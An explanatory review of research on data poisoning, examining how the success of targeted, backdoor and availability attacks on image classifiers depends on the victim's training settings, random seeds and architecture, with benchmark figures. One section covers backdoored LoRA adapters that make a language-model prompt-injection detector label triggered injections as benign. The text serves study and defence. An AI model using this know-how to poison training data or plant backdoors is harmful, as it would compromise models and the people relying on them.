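# How the success of data poisoning depends on the victim's training settings and random seeds

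## What data poisoning is and which choices belong to the victim

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker alters some of the training examples or adds new ones, and the *victim*, a person or system, then trains a model on the result. The altered or added examples are called *poisons*, and the trained model is also called the victim. The attacker can do this without breaking into any system. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who leaves images on the web and waits for a data-collection bot to pick them up.

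In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) used poisons to make networks classify photographs of birds as dogs. They altered 500 dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so the poisons made up 1% of the data. They recoloured each picture faintly and then changed any pixel by at most 8 further steps (out of 255). Every altered picture still looked like a dog and kept the label "dog". The bird photograph they wanted misclassified, the *target*, was unaltered and was not in the training set. They then trained new networks on the whole collection. Most of these networks classified the bird as a dog, while their accuracy on other images hardly changed.

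They did this for ten birds, and for each set of poisons they trained six networks with different *random seeds*. A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Across the network designs and pairs of classes they tried, 40% to 90% of attempts succeeded at this budget, counting every target and every retraining run. Huang and colleagues attributed some of the differences between runs to chance in training. The victim's deliberate choices matter as well. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that attacks were highly sensitive to changes in the test setup.

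Deep networks can fit almost any training data, as *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out, so an attacker who controlled the labels would only need to add the bird itself with the label "dog". Most attacks in this literature are instead *clean-label*, meaning that a human checker would agree with the label on every poison. The attacks described below date from 2018 to 2021 and were built for image classifiers.

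### What the attacker may want

The bird case is a *targeted* attack. It aims at one test input or a small set of them, and the attacker does not alter those inputs at test time.

In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and wants the model to give a chosen label to any image that contains it. The model should behave normally on images without the trigger. The attacker doesn't have to know in advance which images to attack, but needs access to the input at test time to add the trigger.

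*Availability poisons* lower the model's overall accuracy. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls these attacks indiscriminate. A victim who keeps a clean test set will probably notice them. They are also harder to carry out against large networks than against simple classifiers, because an expressive model can memorize the bad examples and still do well on clean ones (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*). Altering a few examples may therefore achieve little. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a later method that alters every image in a dataset. A company might use it to make its published pictures useless to competitors as training data.

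These goals require different measures of success. Turner and colleagues define a backdoor's success rate as the percentage of test images from outside the attacker's chosen class that the model assigns to that class when the trigger is added. One trained model is enough to calculate this rate. For a targeted attack with a single target, one trained model gives only a yes or a no, so measuring a rate requires repeating the attack over several targets or several retraining runs. A new seed can therefore turn a targeted attack from a success into a failure, whereas it would shift a backdoor's success rate. The measure for an availability poison is the loss of test accuracy.

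### The two-level objective

The attacker's problem is one optimization with another inside it. Huang and colleagues write it like this:

$$X_p^* = \arg\min_{X_p}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}};\ \theta^*(X_p)\big)$$

$$\theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(X_c \cup X_p,\ Y;\ \theta\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the bird photograph, $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the label "dog", $X_p$ are the poisons, $X_c$ is the clean remainder of the dataset and $Y$ are the labels. The upper line is the attacker's objective. Its *adversarial loss* is low when a model with weights $\theta^*$ classifies the bird as a dog, and the attacker may change the poisons only within the *perturbation bound*, the largest change allowed to any pixel. The lower line is the victim's objective, which is to fit every training image to its label. The bird photograph does not appear in the lower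 line, so the attacker can influence the weights only by changing the data the victim trains on.

Early poisoning work dealt with support vector machines and other small models, for which the lower problem has an exact solution. But for deep networks, computing how the final weights respond to a change in a poison is intractable, because it would mean differentiating through the whole training run. The lower problem also doesn't determine a unique set of weights, since a large network can fit the same data with many different sets. Geiping and colleagues use more careful notation for this, writing that the weights are *a member* of the set of minimizers, where Huang and colleagues use an equals sign.

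Which member the victim ends up with depends on the route. In its plainest form, a step of training is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha_k\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(B_k;\ \theta_k)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the learning rate and $B_k$ is a small batch of training images. The poisons enter this formula in one place, inside $B_k$, and only when the batch happens to contain some. Everything else comes from the victim or from chance:

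| Part of training | What the victim chooses (training settings) | What chance decides (random seed) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights $\theta_0$ | how to initialize them | their actual values, in training from scratch |
| Size and form of each step | learning rate and schedule, optimizer, regularization | nothing directly |
| Batch $B_k$ | batch size | which images land together, and in what order |
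| Images inside the batch | kind of data augmentation, such as crops and flips | the particular crop or flip each time |
| Number of steps | number of epochs (passes through the data) | nothing directly |

If $h$ stands for the training settings and $s$ for the seed, the victim's weights are $\theta(X_p; h, s)$. An attacker who knew $h$ but not $s$ would want poisons that do well on average over the draws:

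$$\min_{X_p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}};\ \theta(X_p;\, h,\, s)\big)\Big]$$

Huang and colleagues describe the from-scratch problem as an expected value over initializations and possible training paths. An attacker who doesn't know $h$ has to guess it or average over its plausible values as well.

Poisoning is a two-level optimization problem in which the attacker controls only the upper level, the choice of poison, and never sees the lower level, the victim's training. Engineers solve problems of the same form when they search for good learning rates, but Huang and colleagues observe that in that case the same party runs both levels. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker instead alters an input to fool a model that is already trained. The attacker may not know that model, but it is fixed, and the attacker can sometimes send it queries. Zhu, Huang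 and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that poisoning is harder partly because the victim has yet to train the decision boundary that matters.

### Settings, seed and architecture are separate unknowns

An attacker can make a decent guess at the training settings. In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both the architecture and the training procedure, arguing that most practitioners use the same standard ones. No comparable argument applies to the seed. A victim may well set it by hand, but not to get the particular weights and batches it produces, and an outsider can infer little about those from common practice.

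Architecture determines how the layers connect and what the list of weights $\theta$ contains. Changing it therefore replaces the function that the victim trains, whereas changing the settings or seed gives the same function different weights. Huang and colleagues tested these changes separately. They first retrained with new seeds and everything else equal, then changed settings such as the learning rate and batch size on the same architecture, and then swapped architectures while keeping the baseline settings. Without some separation like this, it is hard to tell which unknown made an attack fail.

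Geiping and colleagues assume what they call a *gray-box* attacker, who knows the victim's architecture and may alter a small part of the training set, usually under 1%. The attacker does not know the initial weights, how the images will be batched, or which random augmentations each image will undergo. To match this, they tested each poisoned dataset on eight newly initialized victims. Other authors define the term differently. In *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020), a gray-box attacker also knows the architecture, but by default has the data used to train the victim's pretrained network as well.

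The victim may also hand the whole training job to a malicious contractor, a scenario that Cinà and colleagues treat as a separate case. The contractor picks the training settings and can inspect the finished weights before delivery, so it doesn't have to guess how the settings and random seed will affect the attack.

### Fine-tuning, training from scratch and the named attacks

How much the seed and settings affect the success of poisoning depends on how much of the network the victim trains. An image classifier consists of a *feature extractor*, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which draws boundaries between classes in the space of those numbers. A victim who *fine-tunes* starts from a trained network and either freezes the extractor and trains only the last layer, or keeps training all layers. A victim who trains *from scratch* starts with random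 weights in every layer.

**Feature collision**, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, was made for the frozen case. It takes a base image $b$ (a dog) and looks for a poison that stays close to $b$ in pixels but has nearly the same features as the target $t$ (the bird):

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

When the victim fits a boundary that puts the poison among the dogs, the bird next to it is usually classified as a dog too. Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times on a dog-versus-fish task with a frozen extractor, using a single poison and a different target each time, and it always worked. They warn that this success rate is not typical, since the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 examples and was bound to fit the poison. Chance has little effect in this setup because the extractor is fixed and the loss of a single linear layer is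 convex, so training reaches a near-perfect fit from any start. Most of the boundary's movement came in the first epoch, so they infer that the attack might work even with badly chosen training settings.

A single poison fails when the victim retrains all layers. Shafahi and colleagues compared the features before and after retraining and found that the early layers had changed, moving the poison back near other images of its class while the target stayed where it was. The attack exploits a flaw in the feature extractor, which training on the poison corrects. They overcame this by using 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target, and reached about 60% success over 30 random trials in making the model classify birds as dogs. Even in these trials, the victim started from pretrained weights and trained for ten epochs at a very low learning rate, which presumably kept the extractor close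 to its starting point.

When the victim trains from scratch, there is no feature extractor yet for the attacker to target, and Huang and colleagues measured 0% success for feature collision at every poison budget. I would not treat this as a general rule, though, because Geiping and colleagues put the feature-collision objective into their own from-scratch framework and got 1.25% success on an 18-layer network but 52.5% on a six-layer one, which they attacked with a looser perturbation bound.

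Feature-space attacks rely on a nearly fixed extractor and usually, but not always, fail without one. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the feature-space attack of Aghakhani and colleagues succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with more varied pictures than CIFAR-10, and outperformed gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, its success rate stayed below 3%.

Two refinements also work in feature space. The **convex polytope** attack of Zhu and colleagues surrounds the target with poisons, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. Any linear classifier that labels all the poisons as dogs must then label the target, a bird, as a dog too. **Bullseye Polytope**, by Aghakhani and colleagues, uses equal weights to place the target near the centre of the poisons instead of just inside the edge. The attack can then still work if the victim's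 features differ somewhat from those of the *surrogates*, the models that the attacker trains or downloads as stand-ins for the victim's model.

The **clean-label backdoor** of Turner and colleagues takes correctly labelled images, makes their content hard to recognize, and then adds the trigger. The model relies on the trigger because it is easier to learn. The **hidden-trigger backdoor** of Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, makes poisons whose features collide with those of images that carry the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training data. This attack also depends on a pretrained extractor. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that it doesn't work on networks trained from scratch, and they use gradient matching to build a replacement that does.

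The remaining two attacks try to optimize the two-level objective directly. **MetaPoison** simulates a few steps of the victim's training on a range of surrogates and adjusts the poisons to lower the resulting adversarial loss. Huang and colleagues present it as the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch.

**Gradient matching**, the method of *Witches' Brew*, adjusts the poisons until their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that the bird labeled "dog" would produce. The victim's ordinary training steps then also lower the adversarial loss. The basic attack matches the gradients at the weights of one trained surrogate, but the victim's model starts from random weights and passes through thousands of other sets of weights during training. Geiping and colleagues say the strongest assumption in their theoretical analysis is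 that the gradients stay aligned along that path.

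## Why the same poisoned dataset succeeds in one training run and fails in the next

Suppose the attacker has finished the poisons and the victim has settled on an architecture and training settings. The outcome is still open, because the victim has yet to draw a random seed. For a fixed poisoned dataset, success on a target is therefore a probability over seeds:

$$p(x_t) = \Pr_s\big[\text{the model with weights } \theta(X_p;\, h,\, s) \text{ classifies } x_t \text{ as } y_{\text{adv}}\big]$$

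A researcher estimates the success probability $p$ by training many victims on the same files and counting how many attacks succeed. For a backdoor, each training run instead has its own success rate, averaged over triggered inputs, and this rate varies with the seed. A single reported rate may therefore be the mean across seeds or the result of one run.

### How chance changes the final weights

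**Initial weights.** Many sets of weights fit the training data, and the starting point influences which one the victim's training reaches. Two networks can both fit all 50,000 images and still classify the target differently. The starting point also changes how the poisons affect training. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made against a single surrogate overfitted to that network's weights at that epoch and failed on newly initialized networks. Fine-tuning a downloaded model involves less of this randomness because only newly added weights start at random.

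**Batch order.** Take two batches, A and B, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ at the current weights and matrices of second derivatives $H_A$ and $H_B$. A plain training step on A followed by one on B changes the weights by approximately

$$-\alpha\,(g_A + g_B) + \alpha^2 H_B\, g_A$$

If the batches come in the opposite order, the last term is $\alpha^2 H_A\, g_B$, so the two orders produce weights about $\alpha^2\,\|H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B\|$ apart. This difference is tiny for one pair of batches, but every later step starts from different weights, and one victim model in Huang and colleagues' experiments took 80,000 steps. The seed also determines how many poisons land in each batch. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images and batches of 125, the average batch holds 1.25 poisons, and about 28% of batches hold none.

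Data augmentation randomly crops and flips training images, which shifts or mirrors a poison's perturbation each time the image is used. Two runs with different seeds therefore train on different sequences of versions of the same poison.

**Hardware nondeterminism.** Computers round after each addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on their order. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time. Two runs with the same seed can therefore differ in the last digits after one step, and training can amplify the difference. Strictly speaking, $p$ is a probability over these rounding errors as well as over seeds. Software can enforce a fixed order, but this often slows training. None of the experiments below isolates this source of randomness.

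### Two attacks that both succeed half the time

Two hypothetical attacks both have an average success rate of 50% over many targets and seeds. The *target-dependent* attack always works on half of the targets and never on the others. The *seed-dependent* attack works on every target, but only in half of the runs, and each run is independent of the others.

Against one victim and a randomly chosen target, either attack has a 50% chance of success. The attacks differ if the attacker first trains a few test models on the poisons, assuming that this training resembles the victim's. With the target-dependent attack, the tests show whether the chosen target is vulnerable. If it isn't, the attacker can switch to one that is and be almost certain of success. With the seed-dependent attack, the tests only confirm that each run has a 50% chance of success. That attack does better against a victim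 who retrains regularly on the same data, because five retraining runs give a 97% chance of at least one success.

If ten companies download the same poisoned dataset and each trains a model, both attacks compromise five models on average, but the target-dependent attack compromises either all ten or none. The seed-dependent attack has a 99.9% chance of compromising at least one model and an 89% chance of compromising between three and seven. An attacker who needs only one compromised model would therefore prefer the seed-dependent attack, while an attacker who wants all ten would choose the target-dependent attack and test it beforehand.

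Training several models and taking a majority vote doesn't protect the victim against either attack. Under the target-dependent attack, all the models make the same mistake. The seed-dependent attack succeeds in half of the runs, so if the other runs all give the correct label and the number of models is odd, the majority is wrong half of the time, however many models vote. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it hurts the victim when the poisons succeed in more than half of the runs. With eleven models, an attack that works in 40% of runs wins the majority vote 25% of the time, and one that works in 60% of runs wins it 75% of the time.

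Checking whether the models disagree is more useful. Five models trained with different seeds would disagree about the target photograph 94% of the time under the seed-dependent attack and never under the target-dependent one. But the disagreement appears only when someone submits that photograph, and clean models also disagree about difficult images.

In real attacks, success depends on both the target and the seed. Huang and colleagues made poisoned frog images to target 20 different airplane photographs and trained at least a dozen victim models for each photograph. Success rates differed greatly between photographs, and they concluded that the particular target mattered more than the pair of classes. Separating the effect of the target from that of the seed requires several runs on each of several targets.

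An average over target classes can also hide all-or-nothing results. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, compared nine backdoor attacks on systems in which several organizations hold different information about the same people and train a joint model. On a dataset with three classes, one attack had an average success rate of exactly 33.33%. This would happen if the model put every triggered input in the same class, so that the attack succeeded completely when the attacker wanted that class and failed completely otherwise. Partial success on all three classes could also produce this average.

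### When the seed decides the outcome

A natural explanation is that seeds matter most when an attack is barely strong enough to work, and matter little once it succeeds almost every time. The clearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained 72 networks with different seeds at each of three poison budgets, all for one target bird. They tracked a version of the adversarial loss that is below zero exactly when the network classifies the bird as a dog.

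The attacker's loss started at about the same value in all the networks. Without poisons, it rose to around 12 and every attack failed. When poisons made up 5% of the data, it fell to around −6 and nearly every attack succeeded. At 0.5%, it stayed near zero, with some networks ending above it and others below. The training and validation accuracy curves looked the same for all three amounts of poison, so the victim could not have used them to tell whether an attack had succeeded.

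If the final loss has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over seeds, and its distribution is roughly bell-shaped, then

$$p \approx \Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\mu = 0$ the attack is a coin flip. At $\mu = -2\sigma$ it succeeds in about 98% of runs, even though the seed still shifts the loss by just as much. This also exposes a gap between $p$ and the attacker's usual objective of a low average loss. Pushing an already successful run further below zero lowers the average without adding a success.

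Part of the explanation is arithmetic, since a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%. Another part is the claim that, in training, a stronger attack shifts the centre of the losses more than it widens their spread. The three groups of curves support this claim, but only for one bird image.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the random seed used to make the poisons also matters. They made six sets of 500 poisons against the same bird, changing only that seed, and trained 300 victims on each set. The six distributions of loss overlapped almost perfectly. All were centred near zero, so about half of the 1,800 victims misclassified the bird. For this target, success depended almost entirely on the victim's seed, and the attacker would have gained almost nothing by rerunning the same procedure to get better poisons.

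Making 5,000 poisons together and putting only 500 of them into the dataset moved the distributions towards success, although the budget was the same. The threshold number of poisons therefore depends on how well the attacker makes them.

The loss on the target also fluctuated considerably from step to step within a run. When that loss hovers around zero, stopping training slightly earlier or later could presumably change whether the attack succeeds. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and variance of attack success across seeds and training epochs, not only for the final model.

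### Initial weights and batch order in a small network

Huang and colleagues varied all the random elements of the victim's training together. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, tried to separate them. Their attack on simple convex models, such as support vector machines, adds poisons one at a time to pull the victim towards a model chosen in advance. They proved that, with suitable regularization, the victim gets arbitrarily close to that model as the number of poisons grows. The seed matters little for these models because a strictly convex training problem has only one solution.

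The proof does not cover neural networks. When Suya and colleagues tested a three-layer network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, both their attack and a much simpler one became highly unstable. The simpler attack, *label flipping*, labels random images of 1s as 7s. The more it succeeds, the lower the network's accuracy on the 1s in the test set. They used a poisoning ratio of 0.5 and ran each setting four times.

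Accuracy on the 1s varied widely between runs even when the initial weights and batch size were fixed, which the paper attributes partly to the order of the batches. It also fluctuated strongly when the batch size was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Either batch order or initial weights seems able to make the attack unreliable, but four runs per setting are too few to tell which matters more. The paper doesn't state whether each run reused the same flipped images. If the attack selected new ones for each run, some of the variation came from the dataset and not from the victim's seed.

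These results may fit the threshold explanation. About half of the 13,007 training images are 1s. If the attack added enough copies with flipped labels to equal half of the training set, nearly every 1 would appear once with each label. The evidence for the two labels would then be almost equal, and small random differences in training could determine which one the model learns. This interpretation depends on how the experiment counted its poisons, which is unclear from the description.

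In a follow-up, Suya and colleagues better isolated the effect of the initial weights by using the whole dataset at each training step, which left no batch order to vary. Their own attack still worked only after they restricted its poisons to real images of the digit under attack with the wrong label. This modified attack consistently beat label flipping by a large margin when the attacker knew the victim's initial weights. Without that knowledge, the attack was weaker and its results varied widely across ten initializations, though it still beat label flipping.

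Their explanation is that some initial weights already lean towards errors on the 1s, so that fewer poisons are enough to tip them. Each seed would then have its own threshold. Let $k^*(s)$ be the number of poisons needed to succeed under seed $s$, and assume that extra poisons never hurt. The success probability with $k$ poisons is the share of seeds whose threshold lies at or below $k$:

$$p(k) = \Pr_s\big[k^*(s) \le k\big]$$

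Sweeping the poisoning budget with a single seed finds only that seed's threshold for a successful attack. The sweep shows a sharp jump in attack success even if the average over seeds rises gradually.

### Backdoors in language-model adapters

Lelle (2026) ran into a nearly identical problem in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen language model. Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to flag prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a language model with their own instructions. The clean training set had 546 examples. The poisoned examples were injection prompts labeled "benign" that began with the trigger, a citation of an internet standard.

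In the first sweep, which used one seed, the attack succeeded on 1.7% of triggered test prompts with 10 poisoned examples and on 100% with 25. Lelle noted that a single-seed sweep cannot distinguish a sharp transition from a gradual one that varies widely between seeds, so he trained 30 more adapters. The table gives the success rate on 60 triggered prompts, averaged over three seeds for each number of poisoned examples.

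| Poisons | Mean success rate | Standard deviation over seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

The attack's success rose gradually and unevenly with the number of poisons, though it had looked like a sudden switch. The average even fell between 21 and 22 poisons. The spread across runs is mostly largest in the middle of the climb and small at the top, as the threshold explanation predicts. The small spread at 19 poisons is an exception, but a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain, so any single row is weak evidence.

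A more serious problem is that Lelle's seed determined the adapter's initial weights, the order of the data, and which prompts were poisoned. Lelle attributes the spread in the middle of the range to the choice of prompts, arguing that some make better poisons than others. This is plausible, but all three changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much the results would vary on a fixed poisoned dataset.

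Another of Lelle's results fits the explanation poorly. Adapters with half the rank (the setting that determines how many weights an adapter has) reached an average success rate of 52.8% with 25 poisons. That is the middle of the transition, yet Lelle reports little variation between the three seeds. The 50% example suggests a possible reason. A backdoor's success rate is an average over many triggered prompts, which take the place of targets. If the same half of the prompts succeeds in every run, the rate stays near 50% whatever the seed. The seed can change the rate much only if many prompts succeed or fail together.

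An unlucky seed matters less when the attacker does the training. In Lelle's scenario, the attacker trains the adapter and can test it before publishing it, so after a failed run they lose only the time it takes to train another. An attacker who can only poison someone else's data has to accept the result of whatever seed the victim uses.

### Saturated attacks and the exception of WaNet

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested four image backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and poisoning a generous 5% of the training data. BadNets adds a small patch to the image, Blend overlays a second image, BppAttack coarsens the colours, and WaNet slightly warps the picture. The researchers ran each attack with five seeds and measured its success on test images containing the trigger.

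The success rates of BadNets, Blend and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point across seeds. The explanation predicts this stability for saturated attacks, and all three had succeeded on at least 99.8% of triggered images in the main experiments. The seed test did not include lower budgets, where BppAttack in particular was much weaker, so it does not show whether these attacks would become erratic closer to their thresholds.

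WaNet's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% across five runs. Two of the runs produced a weaker backdoor, and they also showed less of the internal activity that Tajalli and colleagues use to locate backdoors. This suggests that the low rates came from the networks learning the trigger less well, not from a quirk of the test images. The attacker's control over training does not explain the variation either, because WaNet and BppAttack both assume that control, and BppAttack's success rate was stable.

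Nothing in the single-run results suggests that WaNet was close to its threshold. The main table lists it at 98.5% in this setting and at 95.3% with only 2% of the data poisoned, and both figures look like saturation. WaNet could still have been near the threshold, but inferring that from the spread and then using it to explain the spread would be circular. It is safer to use the threshold explanation to predict where flips are likely than to justify skipping repeat runs when the first one goes well.

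In the same table, an attack called Adap-Patch succeeds on 92.2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images when 0.3% of the data is poisoned, but on only 30.1% when 5% is. The extra poisons may have weakened the attack, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the seed could also account for some of the drop.

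## How published attacks fared when their training settings were changed

A new seed can flip an attack's outcome even when the victim's training settings stay fixed. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested what happens when the settings change too. They reproduced four published attacks as closely as they could, then changed one part of each experiment at a time to see how far the high published success rates depended on how each team had run its tests. Each feature collision experiment had originally used 30 trials and each convex polytope experiment 50, always on the same pretrained networks. Saha and colleagues had reported only ten CIFAR-10 trials for the hidden-trigger backdoor.

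Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials of each version. They pretrained ten copies of each architecture from different initial weights. For each trial, they picked one copy at random and drew a new target, a new class for the poisons and new images to alter. Each success rate below is the share of these trials in which the attack succeeded, so it averages over both targets and networks.

In their main change to the training settings, Schwarzschild and colleagues added normalization, which rescales the colour values to a standard range, together with data augmentation, and trained using SGD with momentum (the plain training step described earlier, plus momentum). Feature collision and convex polytope were originally tested on networks trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, so for those two attacks they also ran tests with Adam in place of SGD.

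| Attack | Baseline victim | Baseline | Package with SGD | Package with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | AlexNet variant, pretrained, then fine-tuned in all layers | 92% | 51% | 42% |
| Convex polytope | ResNet-18, pretrained, last layer fine-tuned | 88% | 12% | 37% |
| Clean-label backdoor | narrow ResNet, trained from scratch | 86% | 1% | no result |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | AlexNet variant, pretrained, last layer fine-tuned | 69% | 11% | no result |

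(AlexNet is an early design for image classifiers, and ResNet-18 is a more modern one with 18 layers. An earlier version of the paper lists 59% for the hidden-trigger baseline.)

The success rates of all four attacks fell by at least 41 percentage points, but the changes in training settings differed between attacks. The feature collision baseline had neither normalization nor augmentation, and both were added at once, so their effects can't be separated. The convex polytope and hidden-trigger backdoor baselines already included normalization. The hidden-trigger baseline also already used SGD, so that attack's fall from 69% to 11% is the clearest evidence that augmentation makes poisoning less effective.

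For the three attacks on pretrained networks, the researchers also changed the training settings during pretraining, before any poison entered the data. Their results therefore concern the kind of network the victim starts from, and don't show what happens when a victim augments the poisons during fine-tuning. They tested only the clean-label backdoor, whose victim trains from scratch, with the new settings in place while the network was learning from the poisons.

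### Adam against SGD

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their results support this for convex polytope but not for feature collision. With augmentation and normalization on in both cases, switching from Adam to SGD lowered convex polytope's success rate by 25 percentage points. That is about 4.3 standard errors of the difference, far too large to attribute to chance. The same switch raised feature collision's success rate by 9 points, or about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

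A gap of 9 points is not unusual at this sample size. The same paper reports success rates of 24% and 33% for two sets of 100 convex polytope trials in what it describes as the same setup.

The convex polytope figure is also uncertain, because the main text gives 19.09% and the appendix gives 12%. A success rate over 100 trials must be a whole percentage, whereas 21 successes in 110 trials would give 19.09%. Even if the higher figure is right, the fall from 37% is about 2.9 standard errors, so SGD-trained networks still look harder to poison with convex polytope.

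A bigger problem is that the paper's list of CIFAR-10 models has no Adam-trained ResNet-18, which the convex polytope comparison needs. The three versions of ResNet-18 on the list were all trained with SGD. Convex polytope succeeded against the baseline network in 88% of trials. If that network came from this list, it was also trained with SGD, so augmentation would explain the whole fall to 12%, and SGD without augmentation would offer little protection.

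The AlexNet variants for feature collision were trained with either Adam or SGD, but their learning rates also differed, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer. With Adam, the learning rate started at 0.001 and was halved every 32 epochs. With SGD, it started at 0.01 and was divided by ten after epochs 100 and 150. The Adam networks reached 90% training accuracy and the SGD networks 99%.

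### Weak attacks, or attacks tuned to one setup?

The other changes went well beyond training settings, and they hurt different attacks.

| Change to the baseline | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (as in baseline) | 80% | 18% |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
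| Victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's | 4% | 16% | 86% (as in baseline) | 2% |

One reading is that the attacks are weak. Augmentation is standard practice, and victims have a good reason to use it even if they aren't worried about poisoning, because it raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 87% to 95% in these experiments. An attack that works only if the victim gives up those 8 points is not much of a threat. The attacker also had a large advantage in the baselines for pretrained networks, since they made the poisons on the same network that the victim then fine-tuned. This apparently stayed true when the pretraining changed. If so, the poisons failed even though the attacker could tailor them to the new network, and a wrong guess about the victim's settings cannot explain the failure.

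The evidence that the attacks were tuned to one setup is strongest for convex polytope. Its success rate barely fell under the tighter perturbation bound, and it reached 100% when the victim's network had been pretrained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes, before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues list all used SGD, normalization and augmentation, the same settings that had cut the attack's success rate to 12% on networks pretrained on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 already separates those ten classes sharply, especially with augmentation, so a few poisons can't move the boundary much. Changing one component at a time from a single baseline can't reveal this kind of interaction.

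Feature collision seems to work under modern settings if it is given more poisons. In a standardized fine-tuning test with a bound of 8/255 and a network pretrained with the full package on CIFAR-100, it succeeded in 16% of trials with 25 poisons among 2,500 images, 59% with 100 poisons and 93% with 250. Few attackers could place 250 poisons, which is as many images as the victim has for an entire class. With 25 poisons in the same test, convex polytope succeeded in 24% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in 85%, so attacks in feature space can work against these settings when the attacker knows the network.

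I'm less sure about the two backdoors. Neither recovered in the fine-tuning test when the budget rose to 250 poisons. The clean-label backdoor succeeded in 1% of trials and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 10%. But the clean-label backdoor was built for training from scratch, and its success depended heavily on dataset size. With 1% of the images poisoned at each size, its success rate rose from about 6% on 500 images to 92% on 50,000, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. It is therefore hard to judge which attack is stronger from the percentage of poisoned images alone.

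The original papers' choice of classes does not explain their high success rates. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested feature collision and convex polytope on the class pairs from those papers, and the attacks succeeded 80% and 83% of the time, compared with 92% and 88% on randomly drawn pairs.

Their standardized test for training from scratch was harder for every attack. The attacker altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images within a bound of 8/255, and the victim trained for 200 epochs with SGD, normalization and augmentation. Averaged over three architectures, feature collision, both polytope attacks and the two backdoors succeeded about 1 to 3% of the time. That is barely distinguishable from no attack, because a clean network with 95% accuracy gives any particular wrong label to about 0.6% of images. Gradient matching averaged 26% (45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8%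 on VGG11). Geiping and colleagues, who developed gradient matching, had already tested it with augmentation.

Aghakhani and colleagues object that training from scratch is a much harder setting for attacks designed for fine-tuning, including their own. I think they are right that a score near zero in that setting doesn't show how well such an attack works against a fine-tuned network. A victim who trains from scratch can still use these scores to judge which attacks to worry about.

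### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, the online leaderboard of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues still listed only the six attacks from their paper. None of the newer benchmarks below rebuilds published attacks and then varies them one component at a time, as that paper did. Several do change one or two training settings, and their results still show large swings in attack success.

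In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused attacks from the 2021 benchmark to study the choice of target. They ran gradient matching against 100 airplane photographs from CIFAR-10, with each of the nine other classes as the intended label, and trained ResNet-18 from eight initializations per attack. The average success rate was 79%, compared with 45% for the same attack and architecture in 2021. The higher rate isn't evidence that the attack has improved, because their victims trained for 40 epochs instead of 200 and all of the targets were airplanes.

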